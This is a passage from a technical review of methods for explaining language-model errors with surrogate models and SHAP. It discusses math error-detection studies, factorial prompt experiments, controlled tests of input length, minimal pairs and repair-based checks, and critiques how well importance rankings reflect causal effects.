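In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) asked six language models to find the first wrong step in students' solutions to mathematics problems. On the easier of two data sets, the models found it 43% to 55% of the time. Giving them a correct reference solution helped five of the six, but the best reached only 64%.

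A random forest then predicted whether a model would find the wrong step. The most important property, at 17.9%, was semantic recall, which measures how well the reference solution matches the student's work up to the first error. The position of the error was second, at 13.1%. Whether the model could solve the problem itself had an importance of only 1.1%. Srivatsa and colleagues conclude that a reference solution close to the student's approach helps, and that being able to solve a problem doesn't guarantee finding someone else's mistake in it.

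These percentages are forest importance scores, not SHAP values. Such scores usually measure gain, which wrongly ranked fever above cough in the earlier example. They don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction, and they don't give a value for each case, so they can't be used to draw a dependence plot.

The forest's usual importance score also favours properties that can be split in many places. A yes/no property such as "the model solved the problem" has only one split, whereas semantic recall has many, and the best of many splits looks good by chance. If a useless property has ten independent splits, the best of them yields, on average, about 3.8 times the improvement of a useless property's only split. SHAP reduces this bias only partly, because it explains the same trees.

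The low score for solving ability has separate support, however. Srivatsa and colleagues tested its association with success directly and found a correlation below 0.2, which corresponds to less than 4% of the variance in success.

The forest's F1 score was 0.996, compared with 0.572 for a linear model. Srivatsa and colleagues use these scores to measure fit, not prediction on new problems. A forest of fully grown trees can fit its training rows almost perfectly even if the properties are unrelated to the labels. Each row is used to train about 63% of the trees, and those trees reproduce its label. If the other trees are right half the time, about 82% of the votes for that row are correct, so the forest nearly always labels it correctly. A score near 1 on training rows is therefore no evidence that the ranking would hold for other problems.

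Semantic recall also depended on both the input and the model's own skill in one version of the task, where each model first rewrote the reference solution to follow the student's method. In a manual check, 69.6% of Qwen2.5-72B-Math's rewrites were correct, compared with more than 93% for most models. The model's success rate on the easier data set fell from 45% with no reference to 19% with its own rewrites.

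Comparing versions of the reference gives better evidence about matching than the forest does. Replacing the original reference with a rewrite raised Llama3-70B's success rate from 49.5% to 61.3% but barely changed LearnLM-1.5-Pro's. Rewriting also gives a model an extra pass through the problem, so closer matching may not explain the whole gain.

### What recurs and what ages

Length ranks near the top in both *PHRBench* and the multi-agent study, but one measures the length of the prompt and the other the length of the answer. Someone can shorten a prompt before the model runs, but an answer's length partly reflects how hard the question is, and shortening the answer would not make the question easier.

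Longer solutions can also raise the failure rate because they have more steps to guess from. In the mathematics study, random guessing found the first wrong step 18.3% of the time where solutions averaged 5.9 steps, and 9.5% of the time where they averaged 13.3. An error surrogate would attribute this difference to length, even though it doesn't reflect a weakness of the model. Subtracting each problem's chance of a lucky guess from the target would remove this effect.

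Other findings depend on the model or the benchmark. When the solo answers are left out, disagreement among agents predicts failure for the Qwen3 models, while long and uncertain final answers predict it for the Llama models. High entropy in the first round is associated with failure on GSM8K, but higher average entropy is associated with success on the harder MATH500 benchmark. The *PHRBench* scores for the false statement apply only to prompts that contain one.

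None of the four studies refits its surrogate on a later generation of models to test how soon its ranking becomes outdated. *PHRBench* does show how fast the behavior being explained can change. Qwen2.5-7B corrected the false statement in 12.4% of its responses, and Qwen3-8B, a similarly sized model from the next generation, did so in 25.6%. Zhao and colleagues also report that training with reinforcement learning can reverse the role of entropy, so a ranking may not hold even for the same model after further training.

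Rankings of prompt properties may last longer. *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features* found closely correlated importance rankings across five language models, although similarity between models tested together doesn't guarantee similarity to later ones. A better test could use the answers already in *PHRBench* to fit one surrogate to the older models' recoveries and another to the newer models' recoveries on the same prompts, then compare the rankings and check how well the first surrogate predicts the newer results.

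## Experiments that change the ranked property

If question length tops an error ranking, the claim to test is that lengthening the same questions, without changing anything else, makes the network get more of them wrong. This claim can be false even if the surrogate fits perfectly.

Suppose a text model's failure rate depends on a question's length and on how many reasoning steps it needs.

| | Few steps | Many steps |
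|---|---|---|
| Short question | 10% | 30% |
| Long question | 12% | 32% |

Half of the questions are long. Of the long questions, 80% need many steps, compared with 20% of the short ones. The failure rates by length are therefore:

- Long: 0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 32% = 28%
- Short: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%

A surrogate whose only input is length predicts both rates exactly, and SHAP attributes the whole 14-point gap to length. But lengthening a question without adding steps raises its failure rate by only 2 points. The other 12 points come from the steps, which are not an input to the surrogate.

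### Balancing the properties

A full factorial design includes every combination of the properties, and a balanced one includes each equally often. If a researcher writes equal numbers of all four kinds of question, long questions fail 22% of the time and short ones 20%. The table gives mean absolute SHAP in percentage points for both sets of questions.

| Surrogate and version of SHAP | Original questions: length, steps | Balanced questions: length, steps |
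|---|---|---|
| Length only | 7.0, none | 1.0, none |
| Length and steps, marginal SHAP | 1.0, 10.0 | 1.0, 10.0 |
| Length and steps, conditional SHAP | 3.8, 8.5 | 1.0, 10.0 |

Marginal and conditional SHAP agree on the balanced questions, as they do whenever the properties are independent. Even the surrogate without the steps now estimates the effect of length correctly. But balancing only removes confounding from the properties that the researcher balanced. If the long questions also contain rarer words, the 2 points may be partly due to those words.

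If a network fails 20% of short questions and 22% of long ones, a researcher comparing separate sets needs about 6,500 questions of each length for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Minimal pairs require far fewer questions. Each pair is two versions of the same question that differ in one property, so the rest of the question's difficulty is the same on both sides. If lengthening the questions changes 4% of the answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, about 1,200 pairs are enough.

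### A factorial experiment on one prompt

Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, ran a full factorial experiment with a single query, "3+2=". Each prompt began with one of seven instructions, such as "Pretend you're a math expert", or with none. A subset of ten worked examples followed; five of the ten were correct and five were incorrect, such as "2+2=3". Two open models, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B, processed all 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 prompts. The target was the probability that the model's next token was "5", divided by the same probability after the query alone. This ratio measures success rather than error, but a regression can treat it the same way.

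The regression, with one coefficient per portion of the prompt, explained 72% of the variation for Mistral and 76% for GPT-OSS (77% in the paper's abstract). The ten examples varied independently of one another and of the instruction. A prompt could contain at most one of the seven instructions, so any two of them have a slight negative correlation of −0.14. Treating the instruction as one property with eight values removes this correlation. Position and prompt length did not vary independently of the examples, because each example had a fixed position and adding one always made the prompt longer.

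All five incorrect examples lowered the score in both models. The instructions had less consistent effects. Telling the model to pretend to be a mathematics expert lowered GPT-OSS's score by 3.06 on average but raised Mistral's by 0.05.

Lauziere and colleagues also calculated Shapley values for the portions, found that they correlated with the coefficients at 0.969 and 0.997, and took this as validation of the method. The agreement is weak evidence in this design, because an example's coefficient and its Shapley value are both averages of the changes in the score from adding that example to each combination of the other portions. They differ only in that the coefficient weights all combinations equally and the Shapley value does not.

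A better check is the score of the query alone, which is 1 by definition. The regressions predict 1.60 for Mistral and 3.32 for GPT-OSS. So a surrogate can be far off at a particular combination even when the properties are balanced and the R² is high. These errors arise because the simple regression leaves out interactions. For example, two incorrect examples together usually did less harm than the sum of their separate effects.

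A SHAP ranking still depends on prevalence after balancing. Each example appears in half of the prompts and each instruction in an eighth. For GPT-OSS, the instruction "To do subtraction, subtract the two numbers." has a coefficient of −0.774, slightly larger in magnitude than the −0.745 of the incorrect example "1+3=2". Its mean absolute SHAP, 2p(1 − p)|d|, is only 0.17, against 0.37 for the example. The researchers chose those frequencies, so the ranking is weak evidence about prompts in normal use. It is safer to take the effect sizes from the experiment and the frequencies from real inputs.

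The study's p-values don't show whether its results extend to other sums. Each model received one query, and a different query could give different coefficients.

### Controlled tests of length

Researchers have tested length more directly than any other property. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five language models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information. The drop was similar when this information came immediately before the question. Length alone can therefore cause errors, and its effect can be much larger than in the invented example.

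*Beyond Context Length* (2026), an observational study, finds much smaller drops. Within a task, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of length is associated with a drop of 0.75 points when the relevant evidence is narrow and 1.64 points when it is broad. These figures don't contradict the experiment, because the tasks, the models and probably the ranges of length differ. A fair comparison would require lengthening the observational study's own questions.

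The effect of added length also depends on the problem. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) ran 30 problems from a mathematical olympiad benchmark 50 times each, with and without a long added input. Accuracy fell mainly on the medium and hard problems. The study sorted the problems by accuracy without the added input, so some probably counted as easy through luck, and accuracy on them would have fallen when they were run again anyway. This bias would exaggerate the loss on easy problems, so the finding that the loss was mainly on harder ones is more convincing.

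The added text also shortened the models' reasoning. For Qwen3.5-27B, adding a few hundred tokens could shorten it by 18%, and longer additions halved it. If shorter reasoning causes errors, then longer prompts cause some errors indirectly. Marginal SHAP does not count this indirect effect toward prompt length if the surrogate also includes reasoning length.

*ProgramDistill* (2026) examines nearly the same question as the invented example. Coding agents make a series of repairs that depend on one another, and deeper tasks, which have more repairs, also produce longer prompts. Most of the growth in prompt length occurs by the fourth level of depth, but scores keep falling after that. Scores also tend to fall with depth among runs of similar length. Within a single task, longer prompts go with slightly better scores (a correlation of 0.11). These results suggest that the number of steps explains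 the falling scores better than prompt length does. They aren't a full experiment, though, because prompt length depends partly on what the agent does.

Comparing similar cases in this way is a reasonable compromise when nobody can edit the inputs. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) pairs failed mental-health prompts with successful ones that are similar on three of four elements, such as the user's background, and compares them on the fourth. In the invented example, comparing long and short questions with the same number of steps would give the correct 2 points. But matching can only balance properties that someone has measured.

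### Templates and minimal pairs

Templates make it easier to vary several properties separately. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) uses the same wording each time it asks models how many items a list contains. The lists have 3 to 15 items and come in five forms, including common words, rare words and random strings. Each combination of length and form has 20 lists, for a total of 1,300 prompts, so list length is unrelated to rarity.

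Even here, the random-string condition changes two properties at once. Random strings take about four times as many tokens per item as common words, and they are also unusually distinctive. If a model counted them badly, the number of tokens would be one possible cause, but good counting might only mean that their distinctiveness offset a real difficulty with tokens.

Minimal pairs can also test whether a model responds to the right part of its input. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) edits only the last observation an agent receives. Some edits change the correct action and others don't. Both kinds are necessary, because an agent that ignored the observation would pass every test where the correct action stays the same, and one that switched its action after any edit would pass many of the tests where the correct action changes.

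*PHRBench* already has part of this structure, since it attaches several false statements to the same question.

### Comparing observation with intervention

No published study seems to have changed the input property that SHAP ranked highest in an error surrogate and compared the effect with the ranking. Two studies come close in different ways.

In *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) compared observational and experimental estimates of how the amount of training data affects a network's error. They generated the data with probabilistic finite automata, simple machines that write a string by moving at random from state to state. The property they studied was how often a chosen symbol or state occurred in the training data. They measured error as the gap between the network's predicted probabilities and the automaton's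 true ones, counting only cases that involved the chosen symbol or state.

For the observational estimate, they sampled data from many random automata, trained networks on that data, and related the error to the number of occurrences the data happened to contain. For the experimental estimate, they used an algorithm to sample data with an exact number of occurrences from a given automaton.

With automata of 50 states, more occurrences of a symbol reduced the error in the experiment. In the observational data, the error rose until about 250 occurrences and then fell, because the automata that naturally produced few occurrences were easier to learn. An error surrogate with the count as its only property would have learned this pattern, and its dependence plot would have wrongly shown that more occurrences increase the error at low counts.

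The experiment removed the link between the count and the automaton, but not all of the count's links to other properties. For instance, data with more of one symbol may also have longer strings, so part of the measured effect could be due to string length.

In *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026), by contrast, SHAP and intervention mostly agreed. The researchers changed the inputs of Pulse, a simulator of human physiology, almost entirely one at a time and ranked them by how much the outputs moved. They then fitted a tree surrogate to the same data, and SHAP identified largely the same top three inputs. This agreement is expected because inputs varied by design have little correlation that could distort the surrogate. It shows that SHAP can recover a ranking of effects under these conditions, but not that it does so with the correlated properties of ordinary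 inputs. Pulse is also not a neural network, and the surrogate predicted its outputs, not its errors.

### Tests by repair

Developers could also test a ranking by using it to improve the network. If rare words rank highest, a developer can collect more training examples with rare words, retrain the network and see whether its error falls.

Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) tried a repair guided by SHAP in *TuneAhead*. TuneAhead uses a boosted-tree surrogate to predict how well a language model will score after fine-tuning (further training on a chosen data set). The surrogate's inputs are 24 properties of the data and of a short trial run. On 370 held-out runs with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its predictions had an R² of 0.99 and a typical error of 1.47 percentage points.

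For one run that was correctly predicted to fail, SHAP attributed the prediction to unstable training, a poor "landscape flatness" score, and many duplicates and outliers. Luo and colleagues lowered the learning rate, changed the optimizer's momentum settings, and removed near-duplicates and outliers. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, rose from 20.2% to 48.7%.

The result shows that the run could be repaired, but not that the ranking was right. All four changes were made together, so any one of them could account for the gain. The repair was also not compared with one chosen without SHAP, such as lowering the learning rate. MMLU questions have four options, so a score of 20.2% is below the 25% expected from random guessing, and almost any change that stopped the training from damaging the model would have raised the score a great deal.

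Loss stability is an important property, but it is also unclear whether a low value means a steady run or an unstable one. The paper defines it as the variance of the training loss, so a low value should mean a steady run. Yet the paper treats the failed run's low value of 0.20 as a sign of instability. The reported values may be on a reversed scale. If they are not, the loss was steady and lowering the learning rate was the wrong response.

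A factorial version of this test would show what each change contributes, and it would be feasible to run. Testing all 16 combinations of the four changes with three seeds each would take 48 runs. At about 3 GPU-hours per run, the average in the paper's compute example, the total would be about 144 GPU-hours. Further runs could test a change to a low-ranked property for comparison.

*PARLEY* (2026) uses a similar design to study pairs of language-model agents that solve puzzles together. It uses a regression to relate six patterns of failure to the outcome of a conversation, then tries to fix the failures by adding one instruction for each pattern to both agents' prompts. Because it adds all six instructions at once, the 200 test conversations can show whether the instructions work as a set but not which pattern mattered.

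In the preprint *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?*, Du (2026) avoided this problem by testing two repairs separately and together. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers from documents retrieved by a search. Du started with questions that a small model, Qwen3-4B, had answered wrongly. One repair added missing evidence and the other deleted irrelevant paragraphs.

| Repair | Failures repaired |
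|---|---|
| Adding missing evidence | 197 of 600 (32.8%) |
| Deleting irrelevant paragraphs | 162 of 1,190 (13.6%) |

These edits also change the prompt's length. In a separate sample, adding evidence lengthened it by about 57 tokens and deleting paragraphs shortened it by about 451. Du therefore compared the repairs with sham edits of matching length and position. The real edits still repaired 22.3 and 10.1 percentage points more failures than the shams.

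The sham edits also account for repairs that any edit would produce just by disturbing the answer. The model had first answered every question in the study wrong, so an edit could correct an answer but never spoil one, and even a pointless edit would correct some. Starting only from wrong answers also means that the repair rates don't show how often the edits would spoil right ones.

Du then tried to predict from the original failure which combination of repairs would work. The best predictor got the full pattern right for 63.7% of the questions, slightly less than the 64.6% from always guessing the most common pattern, in which no repair works. It predicted individual repairs somewhat better than chance (an AUC of 0.678). The same question often needed different repairs in different models. These results are evidence against inferring a cause from a single failed answer, but they don't rule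 out a ranking that is correct on average.

### Limits of changing one property

Some properties can't be changed without changing others. Lengthening the question in a prompt also lengthens the whole prompt, and replacing a rare word with a common one often changes the meaning. Translating a prompt can introduce errors as well as change its language. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026), a plan for a study that gives models the same tasks in several languages, warns that such errors could look like an effect of the language.

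When a language model edits one property of a question, it can change others too. According to *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026), when a language model simulates a user in an experiment, different treatments can lead it to make different assumptions about that user. The groups then differ in more than the treatment, so the experiment becomes an observational study. Researchers who edit questions automatically should measure the other properties again after the edit.

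An edited input may also be unnatural. Padding a question with irrelevant sentences makes it longer, but also stranger than the long questions people write, and the network may fail because of the strangeness. Lengthening the questions in two ways, for example with irrelevant sentences and with wordier phrasing, helps to separate the effect of length from that of strangeness. If both raise the error by a similar amount, length is the more likely cause.

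Even a clean effect on the error does not identify the mechanism inside the network. A model might fail on longer questions because it loses track of the relevant sentence or because it reasons more briefly, and both could produce the same failure rate. Du's sham edits likewise show that the content of the evidence matters, but they do not show how the model processes it.

Testing a mechanism requires changing something inside the network. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) strengthened or removed 20 features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler components. The paper compared the effects with the features' SHAP values. None of the eight correlations was significant, but the paper calls this test underpowered. With only 20 features, a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be significant. Across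 a larger set of features, the correlations were 0.18 and 0.15 after adjusting for how active each feature was.
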